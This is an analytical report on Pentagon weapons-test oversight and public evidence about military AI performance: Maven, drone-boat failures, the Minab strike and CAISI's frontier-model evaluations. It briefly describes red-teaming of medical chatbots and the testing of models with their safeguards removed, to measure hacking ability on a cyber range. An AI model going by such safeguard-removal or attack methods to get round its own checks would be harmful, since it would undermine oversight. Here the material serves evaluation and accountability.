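The staffing figures are solid, but the evidence about risk is weaker because it comes mainly from people who had lost colleagues and had an interest in getting them back. As Military Times pointed out, GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. However, an audit of the testing office is unlikely to find such faults, because the office would have no record of the faults it missed.

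The auditors also found that the reorganisation had damaged the restricted channels officials use to share results. The Institute for Defense Analyses kept the office's central store of test data, and when its contract stopped, the office's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure workspace they needed for classified oversight work. Pooling secret results from several programmes requires a common database, a secure room to read it in and enough staff to notice a pattern, and the reorganisation reduced all three.

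The office may not oversee some new programmes at all. The Pentagon uses a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition to field new technology without the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Action officers feared that the armed services could choose this route to avoid tests that the law requires for major weapons. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

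Congress responded to the cuts in December 2025 by requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. It also barred him until September 2027 from reducing seven of the office's test programmes without first submitting a plan. Congress asked for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026. The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget for fiscal 2027 by two-thirds.

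### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 the Pentagon also blocked publication of the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) annual F-35 audit, which Congress requires. It told the auditors that the entire report was controlled unclassified information (CUI). *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, relayed a GAO official's statement that this had not happened to any of the agency's acquisition reviews in two decades. GAO released only the title, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter: Update on Production and Modernization Efforts*, though some members of Congress could read the rest.

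Withholding the whole document kept outsiders from judging whether the restriction was reasonable. The audit may well have contained details about unfinished upgrades that an enemy could use. But it presumably also contained the kind of cost figures and delivery dates GAO had published for years.

At the end of the month, the test office removed its reports from public view. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Readers now needed a Common Access Card, an identity card that the military issues to its personnel and some contractors after a background check.

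The Pentagon called the removal a proactive measure to strengthen operational security, which means protecting unclassified details that could help an enemy. It said adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine separate facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American infrastructure and defence capabilities. A defence official told Responsible Statecraft that the office had moved the reports to a secure network so that only authorised people supporting the defence mission could read them. The official did not say whether future reports would be available only there.

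Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to the removal in a letter to Hegseth, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published on 12 August. They accepted that some findings need to be classified, but pointed out that these reports had never been classified. They argued that publication helps ensure the military fixes critical faults before they hurt or kill service members, and that the public needs the reports to judge whether expensive weapons work. They also linked the removal to the cuts, which they wanted Hegseth to reverse. They asked him to restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August, including what analysis had led to the removal.

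*Administration's Attacks on Pentagon Oversight Will Enable Wasteful Spending and Endanger Troops*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), made a similar case about wasted money and soldiers' safety, and also accused the administration of "keeping Congress in the dark". That accusation goes too far if it means that Congress lost its legal right to the reports, because the director must still send them and answer requests from any congressional committee. But legislators outside the defence committees and aides preparing for hearings used to be able to open an old report in seconds. They also relied on journalists and watchdog groups to read hundreds of pages and tell them which findings mattered.

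POGO found that the office had removed the links but left the files in place. On 17 August, anyone who knew a report's web address or found the report through a search engine could still open it on the Pentagon's website. POGO collected the reports and the oversight lists in a public archive.

### What the two laws require

The dispute involves a law about reporting to Congress and another about posting reports online.

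The reporting law, 10 U.S.C. 139, requires the annual report by 31 January. Since 1994 it has also required the director to send Congress an unclassified version with any classified report. That rule didn't cover reports marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI), because they are technically unclassified. Since the amendment of December 2022, if the report is classified or CUI, Congress must also receive a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls".

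Congress evidently regards this reporting duty as still in force, although an editors' note in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* refers to a 2016 law that ended it at the end of 2021. Congress has since amended the duty and, in December 2025, added subjects that the annual report must cover. The office (DOT&E) also regards the duty as in force. Its acting director stated in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the report satisfied the law, though it is dated March, well after the deadline.

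The posting law, 10 U.S.C. 122a, covers every report that the Pentagon must by law send to Congress. The defense secretary has to put each one on a public website "to the maximum extent practicable". The requirement doesn't apply to a report that contains classified or proprietary information, information exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, or any other type of information that the secretary decides should stay private for national security reasons. The exceptions apply to the whole report, so on a literal reading one sensitive passage could keep hundreds of harmless pages offline.

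Warren and Norcross relied on the reporting law, which requires the director to send a suitable version to Congress. The director had done that long before the office removed the links. The posting law fits their complaint better, but under the U.S. Code it requires online posting only for reports that went to Congress after 26 December 2013, which leaves out roughly half of the 25 years.

For the newer reports, POGO wrote that it was unclear how operational security could override the law. The national security exception is the obvious justification, but it requires a determination by the secretary himself. The Pentagon's quoted statements do not mention such a determination, and Henninger reportedly ordered the removal. The Pentagon would also have to explain why reports it had sent to Congress as needing no distribution controls now required an access card.

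Hegseth has also asked Congress for more power to withhold CUI requested under the Freedom of Information Act, which could weaken the posting law further. If the marking alone became a lawful reason to refuse a request, a report marked CUI could also fall under the posting law's exception for exempt information, and the Pentagon would no longer have to post it. The director would still have to give Congress a version without controls, but the public would see it only if Congress published it.

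### What an adversary could learn from the reports

Aggregation is a real problem because an enemy can combine facts that are harmless alone. Suppose a test report shows that an aircraft's jamming equipment overheats until it gets a software update. A contract notice gives the dates when each squadron will receive the update, and a local newspaper reports that one of the last squadrons on the schedule is moving to a desert base. An enemy could then work out which squadron is vulnerable and for how long. A person could make these connections, but AI can search thousands of pages for them much faster and more cheaply.

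Old test reports could contribute to a search like this by showing which problems have persisted for several years and which upgrades are late. According to the report published in January 2023, for example, delays to a control system and receivers for GPS, the satellite navigation network, increased the risk that American and allied forces would have to operate without it. An enemy planning to jam satellite signals would want to know that. Because weapons can stay in service for decades, a fault described in an old report may still exist.

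Most of what the office published is much less specific than this. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, its summary of cyber testing in fiscal 2014, stated that testers had found critical vulnerabilities in most of the programmes they tested that year. That is alarming to a taxpayer, but a hacker would still have to find the vulnerabilities. The office wrote these reports for the public and could put the details in a classified version. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, complained to Responsible Statecraft that recent reports were so mild that readers could no longer tell good weapons from bad ones. If he is right, an enemy would also learn less from them.

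The gain from removing a report depends on what an adversary can learn without it, and here the Pentagon's case is weak. The reports were on the internet for years, so any competent intelligence service has had plenty of time to save them. Those that did not could use POGO's archive. A private defence website also has a copy of DOT&E's *FY2012 Annual Report*, and another Pentagon website holds the *FY 2006 Annual Report* (2006), marked as approved for public release with unlimited distribution. Removing the links may slow down an amateur or an automated program that only collects material from official pages. It will hardly affect China or Russia, the adversaries best able to use a profile of American weaknesses.

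The argument is stronger for future reports, which nobody has copied yet. A new report can reveal a current fault, and an adversary can compare it with old reports to see which faults remain unfixed. That risk would justify reviewing each new report before publication, which the office already does when it separates classified findings from the rest, but it would not explain why the Pentagon removed reports from 2000 along with the latest one.

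To check its claim, the Pentagon could give an AI model all the other public information about a weapon, such as budget documents, contracts, GAO audits and news stories, and ask it to profile the weapon's vulnerabilities. Officials could then repeat the test with the test reports included. If the second profile contained something new and useful to an enemy, they would know which passages to remove. They could announce that they had found a problem without revealing what it was. The Pentagon's quoted statements give no example of anyone compiling such a profile. Without a check like this, the same argument could justify withholding almost any fact about a weapon, since almost any could help complete a profile.

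The office could protect some information with less harm by withholding the details of a fault until the military had repaired it and tested the repair. A fixed delay would work less well, because a software update may fix one fault within a month while another lasts as long as the aircraft. But Congress decides every year how much to spend on each weapon, and a finding published two years late may arrive after the Pentagon has bought most of the aircraft. The office therefore needs to publish its basic verdict on a weapon on time, even if it delays the details.

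Redaction could keep a weapon's overall test result public, but in the 2022 edition the office removed how the CH-53K helicopter had performed, which readers most needed to know. A better redaction of the report on the Army's goggles would have kept the finding that soldiers did worse with them and removed, if necessary, only the exact light levels at which the goggles failed. Whoever makes the cuts should not work for the service that wants to buy the weapon.

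The removal probably harms accountability more than safety learning. Engineers and programme managers with access cards can still read the reports, and the director must still tell managers about safety concerns. The staff cuts are a greater threat to learning, because fewer people are looking for faults. The two measures also make each other worse, because the Pentagon has asked the public to rely on an internal watchdog that it has made less able to do its job.

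### Since August 2026

Hegseth apparently did not reply publicly by the lawmakers' deadline of 26 August. By early December the office did not appear to have restored the links, and no lawsuit over the removal was publicly known.

Congress has usually settled such disputes through its annual defence bill. It used the bills of 2022 and 2025 to close the CUI gap and protect the office's budget. The next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was before the House in December. The office's next annual report is due on 31 January 2027. Congress is entitled to a version without restrictions, and the Pentagon will then have to decide whether to post it.

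## What is publicly known about how military AI performs in tests

The public has seen very few figures on how accurate military AI is. The annual report of the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, is the obvious place to look for them. In the introduction to its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E listed AI among the technologies that testers must keep pace with, and argued that extensive use of AI makes it more important to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. The introduction gives no error rate for any AI system. The section on Pentagon-wide programmes has ten entries, including the F-35 fighter, but none for Maven, the software that helped American forces choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

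The office may have no such figures to withhold. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same DOT&E report, says that testers need more expertise in software and data analysis to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". The office also recommended simulated test ranges for autonomous systems and planned to study what expertise the test workforce lacks after the recent staff cuts. Most of the figures that are public come from journalists, leaked documents and companies defending their products.

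### Recognising missiles and tanks

An Air Force target-recognition program correctly detected missile threats only 25 per cent of the time in a 2021 test, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. The program had learned from footage shot from one angle, and the testers gave it footage from another. By the Air Force's account at the time, the program gave its answers confidence scores of about 90 per cent, which were badly misleading. No later results for the program appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Air Force retrained it successfully or abandoned it.

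The best-known comparison between military AI and people concerns Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. According to Toh and Ayoub, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent in falling snow.

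These percentages don't show whether Maven helped, because that depends on how soldiers used it. Suppose 100 tanks appear in a day's footage. If soldiers look only at what Maven flags, they never see the 40 tanks it misses, and at their usual rate they recognise about 50 of the other 60. If they search all the footage and use Maven as a second check, the two together might miss only six or seven, provided people and software tend to miss different tanks. The same software could therefore make the unit much worse or much better at finding tanks. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which matter most to civilians.

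The 2024 figures are now out of date. Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that advanced AI can sift through large datasets "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". That may well be true, since image recognition has improved quickly, but his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) gives no accuracy figure to replace the old ones.

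### Failures at sea and in the air

In April 2025 the Navy office that buys drone boats used LinkedIn to publicise a successful demonstration of the software controlling boats made by BlackSea Technologies, but it did not publicise what happened over the next three months.

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril, in an exercise off California. The boats rejected their instructions and stopped in the water, creating a hazard for other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. In a follow-up report obtained by the Wall Street Journal, four sailors complained of safety violations, accused Anduril of misguiding the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force" and possible deaths unless the software was corrected and checked immediately. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces this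 part of the story, including the Navy's reply that it had handled the exercise safely. The Navy ordered a safety stand-down, and Anduril said it later fixed the mismatch between its software and another contractor's, according to Toh and Ayoub.

David Jeans of Reuters described two more incidents in August 2025. In one, which another news outlet had already reported, a BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated while being towed, capsized the support boat towing it and threw the support boat's captain into the water. The other happened in July, during a test off California with one drone boat from BlackSea and one from its rival Saronic. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, the other hit it and flew over its deck. A person with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems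 and the autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

Boats had stopped unexpectedly in May, and the July collision began when another boat stopped. If the same fault caused both, the Navy failed to pass on or act on a warning from its own sailors. But several companies supplied autonomy software for these boats, so the July stop may have had a different cause. Only the test reports could show whether the causes were the same, and they remain unpublished.

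The Pentagon acted before the public knew about the collision. By the time Jeans published his story, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, another supplier of autonomy software. The Navy's buying office was also under review. Private reporting can therefore have consequences. But neither the Pentagon nor L3Harris would discuss why the contract was paused, so other users of the software could not learn from the decision.

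Internal test results had less visible effect on purchases of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry out surveillance or deliver munitions. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary that describes two crashes. In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Altius over Florida, and it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Another spiralled to the ground in a separate test. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced that it would buy up to $50 million more of the drones. Two crashes need not rule out a purchase, particularly under a contract that included testing. Taiwan had already received 131 Anduril drones that year, and its army would not comment on their performance. Ukraine also declined to comment, citing its secrecy laws. The public can't tell whether the Air Force warned soldiers there, who depended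 on the same equipment.

Anduril called the incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests and added that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Flight hours don't measure how often a drone fails, and Reuters could not establish the failure rate. After Reuters contacted the company, Anduril published a much fuller reply. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company acknowledged that "we do fail … a lot" but said the reported failures were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year.

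Anduril's reply included some useful safety information. It said that a software fault had made the launch tube recoil dangerously in one Altius trial, and that the company fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later. It had also repaired the drone boats' software and corrected a fault that sent a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, spinning to the ground during an Army exercise in Germany. The company acknowledged that intense jamming early in the war in Ukraine had left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. It also said that an Army brigade using Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in an exercise than units without it, but readers can't check this figure without knowing how effectiveness was measured.

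Not all of these failures involved AI. The Ghost X crashed because of a rotor problem, according to the company. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that a mechanical fault damaged the engine of an Anduril uncrewed fighter jet before a planned flight. It also mentions an interceptor drone that crashed and started a 22-acre fire. Such accidents provide little evidence about whether a drone can recognise a target or choose a safe route.

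### A test that the Pentagon published

In January 2025 the Pentagon published some results from a test of medical chatbots. More than 200 people, including military clinicians and health-care analysts, tried to make three popular language models fail at summarising a doctor's notes and giving medical advice. They recorded more than 800 findings of possible biases and vulnerabilities, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Humane Intelligence, an outside group, organised the exercise with the Pentagon's AI office.

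The 800 findings don't give an error rate, because a finding could be a dangerous dose or a clumsy sentence, and the total would have risen if the participants had spent longer looking. To compare the models, a hospital would need to know how many attempts the testers made with each one and how serious the failures were. A military health official said in the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) that the findings would be crucial in shaping policy, but this was a plan and doesn't show that anybody had fixed the problems.

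Still, the Pentagon announced what the test covered, who took part and that it had found many problems, without publishing prompts that would make the chatbots fail. The decision to disclose this was easier than it would be for a targeting system, because an enemy gains little from knowing that a chatbot summarises medical notes badly.

### Counting failures and successes

Leaked results are mostly failures, because people tend to contact a journalist when something has gone wrong, while official announcements and company statements are mostly about successes. Combining the two does not produce a fair sample.

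Suppose two companies each run 1,000 tests and publicise 1 per cent of their successes. The first fails 100 tests, and one failure in ten leaks. The public hears about ten failures and nine successes, so the company appears to fail more than half the time. The second fails 200 tests, but only one failure in a hundred leaks. The public hears about two failures and eight successes, so the second company appears to fail only a fifth of the time, even though it fails twice as often as the first.

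The published cases therefore can't show how often military AI fails, whether it is improving or which company makes the best systems. But a single case can disprove a general claim. The Air Force test shows that a program can give wrong answers with high confidence when the camera angle changes, and the drone-boat exercises show that software from different contractors can fail when the Navy combines it.

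### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

The Pentagon has been open about Maven's speed and popularity. Stanley testified to legislators that AI had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, elsewhere, that it had cut targeting coordination time from weeks to hours. He added that the platform had more than 50,000 users and that the war had settled whether the technology worked. But he did not say how many of the 13,000 targets Maven had identified, how many of its suggestions analysts had rejected, or how many strikes had hit the wrong target. If just 1 per cent of the 13,000 targets were mistakes, that would be 130 mistaken targets.

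On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in the town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not released its findings by late November. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the inquiry who blamed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, repeats the officials' account, but its headline exaggerates the role of AI, which was only one of the causes they gave.

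凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, gives more detail. Intelligence agencies had listed the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

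If this account is right, testing how well Maven recognises buildings might not have revealed the problem. Testers would have had to put an old entry in the database, add newer evidence that contradicted it, and see whether the software or its users noticed. They would also have had to ask the users what they thought the software was checking. The case shows that a restricted channel can fail even when nobody hides anything, because the analyst's correct report did not reach the people choosing targets.

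Maven's exact role in the Minab strike remains unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the target.

### What legislators asked

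On 12 March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats, led by Representatives Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, sent a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. They asked what AI did in the war and whether and when people reviewed its work. They also asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether anyone had verified the target. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request a few days earlier.

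Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee did not know the answers either, although they have clearances to see secret information. Those clearances are of little use if the Pentagon does not volunteer the results and the committee's chairman does not ask for them. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, said Congress needed much more information. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, said he lacked enough detail to know whether a person always approved strikes, but added, "I'm not looking for detail like that." Rob Wittman, another Republican member, was confident that a person always decided whether to use a weapon. The Pentagon did not respond to questions for NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

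*As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that when senators raised the subject at a hearing in late April, Hegseth talked about the advantages of AI in targeting and other work. An anonymous source told The Independent that Claude, an Anthropic AI model that Maven used, helped staff understand intelligence reports but did not choose targets.

Assurances that people make the final decision do not show how often the software is wrong or how often people catch its mistakes. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People under time pressure tend to accept a computer's suggestion. Toh and Ayoub cite media investigations of Lavender, an Israeli system that scores how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Some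 Israeli analysts reportedly checked its suggestions against one piece of human intelligence instead of the usual two, and others reportedly accepted them without corroboration. The Israeli military says its analysts verify such intelligence.

In June, Representative Yassamin Ansari's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed that the Pentagon report on the accuracy and reliability of AI used in the Iran strikes, including false positives, false negatives and their consequences. The report would have been unclassified, with a secret annex if necessary. No such report has become public. In July, a bipartisan group of legislators introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That month, other lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release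 its findings on the school strike, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, is more concerned about whether anyone checks the results of a strike than about whether a person or a machine chose the target. He told O'Connor that without such checks, militaries can't know whether their tools make things better or worse. He also said they rarely ask for AI features that would help prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. If he is right, the most important figures about Maven may be missing because nobody collected them.

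### Untested or secret

When a figure is missing, outsiders usually can't tell whether the military is keeping it secret or never ran the test. Publishing more documents would supply the figure only if the test was run.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for work with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that the models had clearly not been appropriately assessed. She told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than these awards did, and that the models' public results suggested they would fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She accepted that some experimental contracts may not need testing first, but thought these did because the Pentagon meant to use the models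 for critical national security problems.

The Pentagon replied that it "will assess" the models' risks during the prototype work and would follow "risk management practices" throughout. An official declined to explain further, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The future tense suggests that the Pentagon had not finished testing the models for military tasks when it signed the contracts. Some testing may already have taken place, however, and Khlaaf had no access to secret results that might have proved her wrong. Anthropic said that it tests its models rigorously for safety and cited public rankings of how well they resist manipulation. Those rankings are evidence about the models in general, but not about how they perform with military data.

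The Pentagon requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In 2019 it disclosed that no weapon had ever needed such a review, so it had no reviews to withhold. When asked again in 2023, it declined to comment on individual weapons, according to Toh and Ayoub. After that, outsiders no longer knew whether any reviews existed.

The military can also test a system without setting a standard for passing. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials developing the Army's augmented-reality goggles had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would find the device acceptable. More openness about test scores would not have helped much, because officials had not decided what counted as a good score.

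In other cases, a company has the information that testers need. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first central AI office, said the government could do far more with the weights than by using the finished model. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, since anyone with the weights could copy the model, but refusing limits what even a cleared government tester can find out.

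The Army had a similar problem with a battlefield communication system from Anduril, Palantir, Microsoft and other contractors. Army reviewers warned in an internal memo, reported by Reuters (2025) in October, that the Army could not control what users saw or did because the system was a "black box", which left the system open to attacks and leaks. The Army said it had dealt with the problems immediately, and Anduril said engineers had corrected them within weeks. The reviewers found the weakness despite their limited access, and their restricted memo apparently led to a repair before the weakness became public.

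Toh and Ayoub argue that company ownership adds a third layer of secrecy to the two that Ashley Deeks described in *The Double Black Box*. They also object that the Pentagon hired Scale AI, which supplies it with language models, to develop a way of testing such models, and that industry leaders want established vendors to certify their own software. It makes sense to use companies' test data, since they often know their products best. But if the government neither repeats the tests nor obtains the data, it can't tell whether a system is reliable or just presented well.

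Shanahan thought the Pentagon could say more about testing without revealing anything sensitive. He told DefenseScoop that when he ran the Pentagon's AI office, he refused to give journalists the details of its work but felt he owed the public an explanation of how it tested AI. He wished the Pentagon had answered the questions about frontier models by saying it would work closely with the four companies on testing.

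## US government tests of frontier AI models become classified

The Pentagon bought access to frontier models in 2025, but a civilian office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the government's main tests of such models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025.

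In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities and gave the deciding role to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA, part of the Defense Department, breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The test results could matter to anyone who runs a computer network, but few of those people have a security clearance.

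### How CAISI tests a model

Companies take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since it was called the AI Safety Institute, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI examine models before and after public release.

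Companies train their public models to refuse requests such as help breaking into a bank, and they add filters that block dangerous answers. If a model refuses, a tester can't tell whether it could have done the job. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Outsiders who test the public version can measure how much help an ordinary customer can get, but usually not what the model would do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed the filters.

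Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, and they advise CAISI through a national security task force called TRAINS. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, where evaluators could use secret material, such as a hacking technique that the NSA would not put on an ordinary computer. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" in such facilities, but NIST wrote only that the agreements support such testing.

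One of the tests is a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to attack step by step. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers record how far the model gets before it has used up a fixed amount of text. The range is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a way through.

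By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. NIST did not say they were published, and its list of CAISI's publications includes only a handful of model evaluations, though some reports describe all 40 as published. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of CAISI's results were therefore not public before Trump signed his order.

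### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Readers could learn a lot from the few evaluations that CAISI did publish. On 1 May 2026 it released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) compared it with American models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It named every model, gave the scores and explained how it had run the tests. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

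| Benchmark | Could developers have trained on it? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes, it is public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes, it is public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No, CAISI keeps it private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Unlikely, few outsiders have seen this set | 79% | 63% | 46% |

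DeepSeek's own figures put DeepSeek V4 level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap may come from the choice of benchmarks, since DeepSeek V4 scored close to its rivals on the public ones and far below them on the private ones.

A model trained on the public questions would produce this pattern. But the private tests may be harder, and scores above 90 per cent leave little room for a gap. CAISI is also an American office that tracks the international competition in AI, so it might have been tempted to choose tests that made a Chinese model look bad. It guarded against this by committing to its benchmarks in advance.

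CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

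On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 13 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

A buyer could also learn that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published all this without printing any of PortBench's tasks. The decision to publish was easier than it would be with an unreleased American model, because CAISI could download DeepSeek's model and did not need to promise anyone confidentiality.

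### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for assessing models' hacking abilities. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets it, after consulting other officials. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". NIST is only consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI.

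The same section requires a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the definition. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The section does not authorise mandatory licences.

The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process. It does not classify the framework (the rules for taking part), and it does not require CAISI to stop publishing.

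The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined, that important developers might decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that hackers might target federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer can't use it to challenge a decision in court. This is standard in executive orders, and the developer may still be able to sue under other laws.

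### The reported pause

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. The officials reportedly included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but her quoted reply did not confirm or deny the instruction.

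If CAISI did pause, it soon started publishing again. On 17 July it released its findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the full *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) is 21 pages long. The joint British and American results for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed on 23 July. According to an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI published an assessment of the newer GLM-5.3 on 17 September.

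Every model evaluation that NIST listed between the order and 6 December was of a Chinese model. The office has also continued to publish its methods. Its draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user, is open for public comment until February 2027. The office has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

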